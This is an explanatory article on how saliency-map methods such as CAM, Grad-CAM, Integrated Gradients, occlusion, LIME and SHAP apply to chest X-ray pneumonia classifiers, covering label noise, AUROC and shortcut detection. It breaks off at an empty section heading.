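# Saliency maps for chest X-ray pneumonia classifiers: checking the model, and what altered maps would do to clinical trust

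## What a pneumonia classifier does and why its accuracy is not enough

A pneumonia classifier is a program that takes a chest X-ray and returns a score, a number that should be high when the patient has pneumonia. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on many thousands of X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The score comes without an explanation, so developers often add a saliency map, or heat map, a coloured overlay marking the regions of the X-ray that contributed most to the score. How much people can learn from the map depends partly on what the score means, which depends on the disease and the labels.

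### Pneumonia on an X-ray

Pneumonia is an acute lung infection that kills more than 2.5 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) figure cited in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* (Zhu, Bak and Gao, 2026). Healthy lung looks dark on an X-ray because it is full of air. When infection fills the air spaces with fluid and cells, the region turns white. Radiologists call the white area an opacity, and a dense one a consolidation. *Radiologic Diagnosis and Hospitalization among Children with Severe Community Acquired Pneumonia* sets out the WHO criteria, which describe a dense or fluffy opacity that often contains an air bronchogram, the dark outline of an airway that still holds air.

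*Diagnostic and Prognostic Roles of Procalcitonin and Other Tools in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* lists three patterns that pneumonia can produce on an X-ray: an opacity confined to one area or lobe, patches scattered in several places, and an interstitial pattern, which lies in the tissue between the air spaces. Early in the illness the X-ray may look normal, particularly in patients who are dehydrated or have weakened immune systems.

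Other conditions also whiten the lung. Pulmonary oedema is fluid in the lung, often from a failing heart, and atelectasis is the collapse of part of a lung. In *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019) point out that "consolidation" and "atelectasis" describe what a reader can see in the image, while "pneumonia" and "oedema" name disease processes. Either disease can appear as consolidation, and doctors need clinical information and laboratory values to tell them apart. A report reproduced in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) shows the difficulty. The radiologist saw opacities at the base of both lungs, thought atelectasis could explain them but could not exclude infection on top of it, and noted mild vascular congestion.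 The labelling software marked atelectasis, pneumonia and oedema as uncertain.

Diagnosing pneumonia requires both clinical findings and a new opacity on imaging, as Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024) note in *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, so even a perfect reader of X-rays would sometimes misdiagnose it. Doctors who have both kinds of evidence also get it wrong. In *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department*, Simon, Fuge and colleagues (2026) followed 1,385 patients whom emergency doctors in Hannover had diagnosed with pneumonia after a chest X-ray. The diagnosis still stood at discharge for 663, slightly under half, and another 150 turned out to have a heart condition. Hannover's rate of disagreement, just over half, is probably high, since the hospital is a transplant centre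 with many immunocompromised patients and recent multicentre studies put the rate nearer 12%.

### From image to flag

The network passes the image through a series of layers. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger shapes, and the last layer combines the results into a single number, which a fixed formula converts to a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of pneumonia only if somebody has checked that about 70% of patients with that score have the disease. This check is called calibration, and Zhu and colleagues found it in few of the studies they reviewed.

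Someone must also choose a threshold to turn the score into a yes or a no. When the score passes the threshold, the model flags the X-ray, meaning it classifies the finding as present.

In an example with ten patients, the four with pneumonia get scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 from the model, and the six without it get 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. With the threshold at 0.5, the model flags three patients. Two of them have pneumonia, and the third, who scored 0.6, is a false positive. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 2 of 4, or 50%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 5 of 6, or 83%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.15 and the scores stay the same, the model flags all four pneumonia cases but adds a second false positive, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity drops to 67%.

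Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The ten patients form 24 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patients at 0.9 and 0.7 each score higher than all six healthy patients, the one at 0.4 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.2 scores higher than four. The model therefore ranks 21 of the 24 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.875.

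AUROC does not change merely because one hospital has more sick patients than another, which is why Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) chose it for *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*. But a hospital uses a classifier at a particular threshold and on its own mix of patients, and AUROC accounts for neither. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes a network whose AUROC for oedema stayed above 0.82 at a second hospital while its sensitivity at the old threshold fell below 1%.

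The share of patients who have pneumonia matters just as much. Zhu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 15 studies in which AI systems detected pneumonia with a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 90%. Suppose 50 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia. A model with those figures would flag 44 of them, along with 95 of the 950 patients who don't have it, so about two flags in three would be wrong. Measured error rates can be nearly as high. Across twelve findings, two networks and three test sites, Chapagai and colleagues found that between 47% and 66% of flags were false positives.

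### Where the labels come from

All of these figures compare the model's output with a label. For the largest public datasets, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. For *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) searched the reports for disease names, then used grammatical rules to discard mentions that were negated ("no evidence of") or uncertain. In a test on separate reports that people had annotated, only 40 of which were pneumonia reports, the method found 93% of the pneumonia cases, but only 66% of its pneumonia labels were right. The same group later extended the dataset from eight findings to fourteen, as ChestX-ray14.

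*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave the uncertain mentions their own label. It included pneumonia, "despite being a clinical diagnosis", to capture images that suggested infection. The dataset has 4,576 studies labelled positive for pneumonia and more than three times as many, 15,658, labelled uncertain. Each developer who trains on CheXpert must decide whether to treat the uncertain studies as positive, treat them as negative or leave them out. Johnson and colleagues ran the CheXpert software and a second tool on the reports behind MIMIC-CXR. The CheXpert software seldom missed a mention of pneumonia, but only 41% of its "uncertain" labels for pneumonia were correct.

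Radiologists can instead label the images directly. For the RSNA Pneumonia dataset, Shih and colleagues had 18 radiologists re-read 30,000 of the ChestX-ray14 images and draw boxes around suspicious opacities. Three radiologists read each of 4,527 images, and a further expert had to settle disagreements on 30% of those. For VinDr-CXR, Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) had three radiologists label each training image and five agree on the labels for each test image. These radiologists drew boxes around findings such as consolidation, but recorded pneumonia only for the image as a whole. RSNA is therefore more useful than VinDr-CXR for comparing a pneumonia map with a radiologist's box.

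| Dataset | Hospital | Images | Source of labels | Locations marked | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, USA | 112,120 | Software reading reports | Boxes on 983 images | Wang and colleagues |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, USA | 224,316 | Software reading reports; radiologist panels for small validation and test sets | Outlines on some panel-labelled images | Irvin and colleagues |
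| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, USA | 377,110 | Software reading reports | None | Johnson and colleagues |
| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 18,000 | Three to five radiologists per image | Boxes for 22 findings, pneumonia not among them | Nguyen and colleagues |
| RSNA Pneumonia | Subset of ChestX-ray14 | 30,000 | One to three radiologists per image, plus adjudication | Boxes around possible pneumonia | Shih and colleagues |

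Labels from panels of readers avoid the errors of text-mining, but they are still not diagnoses. The RSNA readers had no clinical information and were told to imagine a patient with cough and fever. A positive label in that dataset means that the X-ray would look like pneumonia in such a patient.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Errors in the labels, known as label noise, can raise or lower a reported AUROC even when the model stays the same. In the ten-patient example, if the radiologist left pneumonia out of the report on the patient at 0.7, the software labels that patient healthy and the AUROC drops from 0.875 to 0.76. If instead the healthy patient at 0.6 has oedema and the report called it pneumonia, the AUROC rises to 0.96, because the label is now wrong in the same way as the model's score.

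Omissions of the first sort are common for some findings. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) compared MIMIC-CXR labels with expert readings of 2,160 images and found 1,066 enlarged hearts that the labels had missed. In 1,011 of these, the radiologist had not mentioned the heart. The labels agreed better with the experts on atelectasis and fluid around the lung. Radiologists presumably omit pneumonia less often than a large heart, since pneumonia calls for treatment, but the study gives no figure for pneumonia. Cleaner labels can also raise a classifier's score. Chapagai and colleagues saw average AUROC rise from 0.829 on the training hospital's text-mined labels to 0.893 on the VinDr-CXR panel labels, and they think the better labels are a likely reason.

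Shared mistakes are more worrying because they make the model look more accurate than it is. Hofmeister and colleagues trained a network on 700,555 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. It reached an AUROC of 0.985 on held-out images from the same datasets, whose labels came from radiologists' routine readings. But its AUROC was about 0.74 on 430 patients for whom a panel of experts had settled the diagnosis using all the scans, laboratory results and the later course of the illness.

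Labels cannot explain all of that drop. The 430 patients came from other hospitals, and about 60% of the X-rays showed bedridden patients, whose images are harder to read. The 0.985 may also be too high. Zhu and colleagues warn that near-perfect AUROCs may come from overfitting or from test data leaking into training, and Hofmeister and colleagues count 62,298 pneumonia cases in CheXpert, about three times the combined number of positive and uncertain studies in the original table. Still, senior radiologists who read the 430 patients' X-rays did no better than the network against the panel, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.78, which suggests that much of the limit on accuracy comes from the X-ray itself.

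The choice of labels can change which model performs best. Fytas and colleagues collected 650 X-rays from Cambridge, with one set of expert labels based on the images and another based on the reports, and found that switching between the two changed the ranking of the models. They do not treat either set as the truth. Unlike a panel that sees only the image, a radiologist who writes a report usually knows why the patient came in.

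### What a good score leaves open

Even if the labels are sound and the AUROC is high, the model may be relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. X-rays contain many possible shortcuts. Johnson and colleagues mention text printed into the image that names the ward, such as "MICU" for the medical intensive care unit, where patients are more likely than most to have pneumonia. A model that learned to use the ward's name would do well on test images from the same hospital.

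External validation, or testing the model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data, can reveal that the model relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut may not exist there. However, a lower score does not show which shortcut the model used, and the model may still rely on one if its score holds steady, since two hospitals can share the practice that creates it.

Saliency maps are supposed to fill this gap. People easily confuse a map's faithfulness, which is how accurately it shows what the model used, with its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. If the model relied on the ward's name in the image but the map highlights the lower right lung, the map is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the ward's name and look absurd.

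People use saliency maps for two different purposes. One is to help a developer audit a model. The developer compares maps for hundreds of X-rays with known labels and looks for a pattern, such as heat that keeps falling on the corner with the printed text. A single odd map matters little, and the developer can test a suspicion by covering the text and scoring the image again.

The other use of a saliency map is to help a clinician judge a single prediction without a label to check it against. Shih and colleagues argued that showing where an algorithm locates pneumonia could help clinicians decide whether to trust it. But even a perfectly faithful map may not show that a prediction is wrong. Suppose a model flags pneumonia in a patient who has oedema instead, and the map correctly marks the white area that produced the score. The clinician may still be unable to tell that the diagnosis is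 wrong, because both conditions can whiten the same part of the lung.

### Classifiers in hospitals now

Chest X-ray analysis is already a common use of AI in radiology. Eight of the 16 European and American radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said they use or have used AI for it, which tied it with mammography as the most common answer. Commercial products tend to cover several findings, and some have no output labelled "pneumonia". *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* is a 2026 study of a product with European regulatory marking that detects and localises seven findings. Consolidation, atelectasis and oedema are separate outputs, and the doctor has to decide whether consolidation is pneumonia.

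Some products do show doctors a map. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, also from 2026, intensive care doctors looking for collapsed lungs reviewed the software's heat maps before giving their final reading. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a public clinic in Singapore that has used maps in routine care since January 2025. The clinic runs every chest X-ray through Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which displays a heat map beside a table of abnormalities. Doctors may act on an X-ray that the software classifies as normal before a radiologist has reported it, but a radiologist still reads every image.

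The clinic lowered the threshold from the default of 0.15 to 0.10 to miss fewer abnormal X-rays. In local validation, the lower threshold gave a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. Over ten weeks in 2025, the software flagged 410 of 587 X-rays as abnormal, and some doctors complained that it flagged too many. Several found the map useful for locating a single abnormality. One of them said he could not make a decision from it when it lit up in many places at once.

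## How a saliency map is computed and what it can show

The methods that produce saliency maps don't all calculate the same thing. The class activation map (CAM) is the easiest to understand, because in many chest X-ray networks it can be derived from the formula for the score using only addition and multiplication.

### The class activation map

Many chest X-ray classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter's responses form a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The DenseNet-121 network that Chapagai and colleagues trained turns an X-ray 320 pixels wide into 1,024 final feature maps, each a 10-by-10 grid.

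The network uses these grids to compute a raw score, z, for each finding. It first averages every feature map over all its cells, a step called global average pooling, which leaves 1,024 averages and discards the positions. It then multiplies each average by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias to get z. The network learned a separate set of weights and a separate bias for each finding during training. The fixed formula then converts z to a score between 0 and 1.

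Let Aₖ(u,v) be the value of feature map k in row u and column v, wₖ the weight of that feature map for pneumonia, b the bias, and H and W the numbers of rows and columns. Then

z = Σₖ wₖ × [average of Aₖ(u,v) over all H×W cells] + b

Averaging and adding give the same result in either order. Instead of averaging each feature map and then applying the weights, one can apply the weights within each cell and average over the cells afterwards. The weighted sum in each cell is the class activation map:

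M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u,v)

The average of M over all the cells, plus the bias, is therefore z. Multiplying by the number of cells gives

Σ M(u,v) over all cells = HW(z − b)

The map divides the raw score, minus the bias, into one share per cell. Positive shares raised the score and negative shares lowered it. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. In their slightly simpler version, they set the bias to zero and summed each feature map instead of averaging it, so the map adds up to the full raw score.

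A network with two 2×2 feature maps is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its weights are 1 and −0.5 and its bias is 0.2.

| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | M = 1 × A₁ − 0.5 × A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The network computes z from the two averages as 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.95, which the fixed formula converts to a score of about 0.72. The map's values sum to 3, which matches HW(z − b) = 4 × (0.95 − 0.2) = 3. The top-left cell supplied all the evidence for pneumonia, and the bottom-right cell supplied some evidence against it.

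### Grad-CAM

The class activation map works only on a network that ends in pooling followed by one weighted sum. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers of other networks and retrain them, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) avoided the retraining by taking the weights from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the raw score changes when one number inside the network changes slightly. For each feature map, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of z with respect to every cell and uses their average as the weight. It then forms the weighted sum as before and sets every negative value to zero.

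In a network with a pooling head, raising any one cell of feature map k by 1 raises that map's average by 1/HW, and so changes z by wₖ/HW. The gradient is therefore the same at every cell, and averaging the gradients leaves it unchanged. This makes Grad-CAM the positive part of M divided by HW, and rescaling the map for display removes the division by HW. Chapagai and colleagues computed the maps both ways for eight X-rays, and the results differed by at most 0.000015 on maps whose highest value was 31.25.

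In the 2×2 example, Grad-CAM gives 1 in the top-left cell and 0 everywhere else, so the −1 no longer appears. Suppose a second patient has the same first feature map, but the bottom-right cell of the second feature map is 10 instead of 2. The raw score falls to −0.05 and the final score to 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags the first patient but not the second, even though their Grad-CAM maps are identical.

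Selvaraju and colleagues had a good reason to drop the negative values. In the photographs they worked with, a region that counts against "cat" probably shows a different object, such as a dog, and keeping the negative values raised the error in locating objects from about 60% to 75%. In a chest X-ray, though, a clinician may want to see the evidence against pneumonia, for instance if the network has learned to lower the pneumonia score when the heart is large and both lungs are hazy. The same paper describes how to map the regions that lowered the score by reversing the sign of the gradients. With a pooling head, a developer can simply display M with its negative values in a second colour.

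Grad-CAM has a more serious problem in networks without a pooling head, where a feature map's weight can differ from cell to cell. Draelos and Carin (2020) showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that averaging the gradients can then highlight places the network did not use. For example, if a single feature map has two cells, both holding the value 2, and the weight is 3 on the left and −1 on the right, the left cell adds 6 to the raw score and the right cell subtracts 2. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and gives both cells the value 2, so the region that lowered the score appears as bright as the one that raised it.

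Draelos and Carin propose an alternative, HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient and so returns 6 and −2. They proved that it accounts correctly for the score in any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, meaning a layer with a separate weight for every cell of every feature map. They also proved that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map when the network has a pooling head. Interpreting a Grad-CAM map therefore requires knowing what comes after the last feature maps.

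### From a small grid to a coloured overlay

When software stretches a 10×10 grid to cover an X-ray image 320 pixels wide, each cell becomes 32 pixels wide. If the image shows a 35 cm width of the patient, each cell covers a 3.5 cm square. A printed letter or a small nodule fills only part of a cell, and the map cannot show which part mattered to the classifier.

The overlay usually looks finer than the underlying grid because the software interpolates between cells, producing smooth contours that add no information. The position of each cell is also approximate, since each convolution draws on neighbouring pixels, so the value of a cell in the last layer depends on an area of the image much larger than its own square.

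Coarse grids lose small and thin objects. Zhou and colleagues removed some late layers from their networks to get finer grids, of 13×13 or 14×14, and found that the networks then located objects better. Even at 14×14, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did not highlight the bicycles in one photograph, and they suggested that the frames were too thin for the grid. The edge of a collapsed lung and many tubes and wires are also thin. Pneumonia often fills a larger area, so a coarse map suits it better.

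Software also usually rescales each map so that its highest value is 1, so the hottest colour marks the strongest evidence in that X-ray, however weak it is. The tutorial *When Explanations Lie* points out that this can make weak and strong explanations look equally intense. If every value in the 2×2 example were a tenth as large, the overlay would be the same.

A saliency map can look convincing even for something to which the model assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and the two animals probabilities close to zero. The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still located both animals. The researchers count this as a strength, since the maps withstood the attack. But it also means that a bright pneumonia map does not show that the model found pneumonia, so the reader needs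 to see the model's score and the threshold beside the map.

### Methods that use gradients at the pixels

Some methods trace the score back to individual pixels. The simplest takes the gradient of the raw score with respect to each pixel of the X-ray. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed all these gradients in one backward pass through the network and displayed their absolute values. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

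A gradient map measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed to the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the difference with a function of one variable. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, since a small change in x has no effect, yet x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Similarly, if a consolidation is so large and dense that the network's response has levelled off, making it slightly darker may not change the score, and the gradient map may be nearly blank over the region that led the network to flag the image.

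Input gradients are also noisy. Draelos and Carin describe the maps as so similar to white noise that in practice they look much the same for every finding. A variant called SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added, but the result still shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed to it. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so a pixel that would raise the score if it were whiter looks the same as one that would lower it.

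Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat region by starting from a baseline image, such as a completely black one. The method blends the baseline into the X-ray in small steps and computes the gradients at each step. For pixel i the result is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [average gradient for pixel i along the way from x′ to x]

where x is the X-ray and x′ the baseline. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

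The pixel values in the map add up to the difference between the model's score for the X-ray and its score for the baseline. This property, called completeness, resembles the identity for the class activation map. It gives a developer a simple way to check the software, by adding up the map and comparing the total with the difference in scores. A large discrepancy means the calculation used too few steps.

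The baseline is the method's weak point because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A pixel that has the same value in the X-ray and the baseline gets zero, even if the network relies on it. With a black baseline, a white opacity can get a large attribution and dark lung almost none. A black baseline may be acceptable for pneumonia but would be a poor choice for a collapsed lung, which leaves a dark space with no lung markings. *When Explanations Lie* uses mid-grey by default and has students switch to black to see how the map changes.

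Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method with axioms, which are properties that any fair division of credit ought to have. They prove that it is the only method of its kind that satisfies a certain set of these axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counters that every such proof assumes a particular kind of method and a particular path from baseline to image. The developer therefore still has to choose them.

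### Methods that hide part of the image

The most direct way to find out whether a region of an image matters is to cover it and run the model again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This method, called occlusion, measures how much the score drops when a region is covered. It works on any model that lets users submit altered images and read the scores, including commercial products whose inner layers are inaccessible.

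The size of the square affects the result. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 pixels a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one, but they used photographs of animals. A square much smaller than an opacity may leave enough of it visible to keep the score high. If there are two opacities and either alone is enough for a high score, covering one hardly changes the score, so the map shows little at either place.

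Covering part of an image can also give misleading results. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, hiding a dog's face made the network predict "tennis ball", because a ball was still in view. The grey square used as a cover is a particular concern in chest X-rays because, like pneumonia, it appears as a lighter patch on dark lung. Placing the square over healthy lung might therefore raise the pneumonia score, and that increase would reflect the square rather than the patient's condition.

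LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, hides many regions at once. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divided the image into superpixels, patches of adjacent pixels that look alike, and greyed out random sets of them. They recorded the model's score for each altered image and fitted a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up one number per visible superpixel. The fit gives more weight to altered images closer to the original. Each superpixel's number becomes its value on the map. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that the standard software uses 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images by default, and that the greyed-out images are still unrealistic inputs.

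The accuracy of a LIME map depends on how well a sum of separate contributions approximates the model. If either of two opacities is enough for a high score, no such sum describes the model correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest measuring the fit and showing the result to the user. They also describe a model that classifies photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint. No superpixel can explain that prediction, since the tint is everywhere. A chest X-ray model that responds to the overall contrast of images from a portable machine would have the same problem.

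The superpixels cause problems too. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which grew out of work with medical images, reports that LIME favours sharp boundaries and that noise can greatly change how the superpixels form. Pneumonia often has blurred edges, so the superpixels may follow the ribs instead of the disease. *LIMEcraft* lets users draw the regions by hand, which helps, but they can then test only regions they already had in mind.

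SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for the model's score among the parts of an image. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts as players who jointly produce the score. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that part is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts one at a time. The values add up to the difference between the model's score for this image and the model's average score.

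Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the Shapley value disagrees with Integrated Gradients. The output is the smaller of two numbers, which both have a baseline of 0 and have input values of 1 and 3. Raising either number to its input value changes nothing while the other is still 0, and raising the other then increases the output from 0 to 1. Averaged over the two orders, each number gets a Shapley value of ½. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the number whose input value is 1, because a small change in the other has no effect at any point on the path from the baseline to the input. Both methods assign credit that adds up to the output of 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

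Calculating exact Shapley values is impractical for images, because even 50 superpixels can be present or absent in about 10¹⁵ combinations. Approximations therefore use a sample of the combinations. Kernel SHAP uses LIME's fitting procedure but weights the altered images differently, so that the fit yields Shapley values. Chapagai and colleagues used another approximation, expected gradients, which resembles Integrated Gradients but draws its baselines from a background set of real X-rays, in their case 50.

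Many of these approximations treat the parts of the image as independent, as Lundberg and Lee state. Neighbouring parts of a lung depend on each other, so the calculation includes mixtures that no patient could produce. The result also depends on the background set. If every X-ray in that set has the same ward name in the same corner as the patient's X-ray, that corner gets no credit, even if the model relies on it.

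The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table shows how many times each method runs the network for one finding on one X-ray 320 pixels wide. A forward run computes the score, and a backward run computes the gradients.

| Method | Runs of the network | Finest detail | Needs access to the inside of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 1 forward | One cell, 32 pixels wide on a 10×10 grid | Yes |
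| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | One cell | Yes |
| Input gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | One pixel | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | One pixel | Yes |
| Occlusion, with a 32-pixel square moved 16 pixels at a time | 361 forward, plus 1 for the uncovered image | Roughly the size of the square | No |
| LIME, default settings | 1,000 forward | One superpixel | No |
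| SHAP, as Chapagai and colleagues ran it | 100 forward and backward | One pixel | Yes |

CAM takes little computation, since one forward run produces the maps for all 14 findings. Chapagai and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP on at most 500 X-rays per site because both methods take a lot of computation. A hospital that wants a map beside every X-ray will prefer a fast method, but a developer auditing a few hundred images can use a slow one.

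An experiment in *When Explanations Lie* shows how much the methods can differ on a single image. The tutorial trains a small network on children's chest X-rays, 64 pixels wide, with a bright square 8 pixels wide added in one corner for pneumonia and in the opposite corner for normal. The network classified every marked test image correctly but only 67% of the unmarked ones, so it relied on the squares. On one marked pneumonia image, the square received almost all of the heat in the occlusion map, 57% with Integrated Gradients, 26% with the input gradient and 2% with Grad-CAM. Someone who looked only at the Grad-CAM map would have missed the square, even though it was the feature that mattered most. Occlusion had an advantage in this test because its grey patch was the same size as the square.

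### Why Grad-CAM suits vision transformers less well

A growing number of image classifiers are vision transformers, which do not end in convolutional feature maps. The transformer that Chapagai and colleagues tested cuts the X-ray into 20×20 patches and represents each patch by a list of 768 numbers called a token. It adds an extra class token, which does not correspond to any part of the image. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the others. After the last layer, the network computes the scores from the class token alone.

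The derivation of the class activation map doesn't hold here, because no pooling step averages the patches and no fixed weight connects a patch to the score. The patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero. Chapagai and colleagues therefore had to use the tokens that enter the last attention step. The effect of these tokens on the score depends on attention weights that change with the image, and the map's values no longer sum to any particular quantity. Averaging the gradients over the patches also brings back the problem that Draelos and Carin found.

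Position is also less certain in a transformer, because after several rounds of attention the token for a patch in the left lung may hold information from the right lung or from a label in the corner. The transformer's 20×20 grid is finer than the convolutional network's 10×10 grid, but in Chapagai and colleagues' study the transformer's Grad-CAM maps spread almost evenly across the image, while the convolutional network's maps concentrated on the chest.

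Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 map methods on eight networks and found that a ranking of methods on convolutional networks does not reliably hold for transformers. One method made for transformers, attention rollout, multiplies the attention weights through all the layers to trace how information from each patch could have reached the class token. Its maps were stable but located objects poorly. Attention rollout also does not use the score for a particular finding, so a classifier with 14 outputs would get the same map for pneumonia as for an enlarged heart. Occlusion and LIME need only the images and the scores, so they work on a transformer as they do on any other model, with the same weaknesses.

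### What a map leaves out

Even a faithful map shows only a place and an amount. In the 2×2 example, the top-left cell has the value 4 because one feature map was active there, but it would also be 4 if two feature maps had contributed 2 each. The real network adds up 1,024 feature maps in every cell, and the overlay shows only the total. A bright patch over the lower right lung could therefore come from the whiteness of the tissue, its texture, a blurred edge of the diaphragm or a tube crossing the region.

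A saliency map marks a location but doesn't identify which sign there the network responded to. People usually can't identify it either, because the patterns the network's filters learned have no names. A radiologist who points to the same place can add "there is an air bronchogram here", and a colleague can look and disagree. To get comparable information from a model, a developer has to change one property of the image at a time, for instance by removing a tube and leaving the lung as it was, and see whether the score changes. Covering the whole region removes the tube and the lung together, so it can't show which one affected the score.

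The map also does not explain why the sign should count as evidence of pneumonia. If the network has learned a shortcut, such as relying on feeding tubes because many pneumonia patients in the training data had them, the map will show a warm patch over the tube but not the reason for it. Part of the raw score is missing from the map because the bias, which contributes 0.2 of the 0.95 in the example, belongs to no cell.

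Finally, the map cannot confirm the prediction. The identity Σ M(u,v) = HW(z − b) holds whether or not the patient has pneumonia, so a false positive with a raw score of 0.95 has the same total on its map as a true positive with that score. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the class activation map is a spatial rearrangement of evidence that the score already summarises, not an independent measurement. When a doctor sees a score of 0.72 and then a bright patch on the lung, the patch adds only an approximate location for the same finding, though the doctor may feel that two findings agree.

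## Using maps to find a model that relies on the wrong evidence

A saliency map adds little to a single score, but maps from many X-rays can help a developer tell apart two models that perform equally well. Suppose a test set contains 50 X-rays of patients with pneumonia and 50 of healthy patients. Every pneumonia X-ray shows an opacity in the lung. Each also shows a metal marker in the corner, because the pneumonia ward puts that marker on all its X-rays. The healthy X-rays have neither. Model A gives a score of 0.9 if there is an opacity and 0.1 if there isn't. Model B bases the same scores on the marker and ignores the lungs.

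The two models give the same score to each of the 100 X-rays, so both have an AUROC of 1, and no other measure calculated from the scores could distinguish them. Faithful saliency maps would distinguish them, because model A's would highlight the lung and model B's would highlight the corner. To distinguish the models by performance, the developer needs X-rays that show the opacity without the marker or the marker without the opacity.

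| X-ray | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity and marker | Pneumonia | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neither | Healthy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Opacity, no marker | Pneumonia | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Marker, no opacity | Healthy | 0.1 | 0.9 |

At a hospital that puts the marker on half its X-rays regardless of diagnosis, model A's AUROC stays at 1 and model B's drops to 0.5. A few X-rays in the original test set whose marker didn't match the diagnosis would barely lower model B's AUROC. If 5 of the 50 pneumonia X-rays lacked the marker, model B would score those five the same as the healthy ones. Ties count as half, so its AUROC would still be 0.95. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that real test sets tend to contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high throughout development.

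### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

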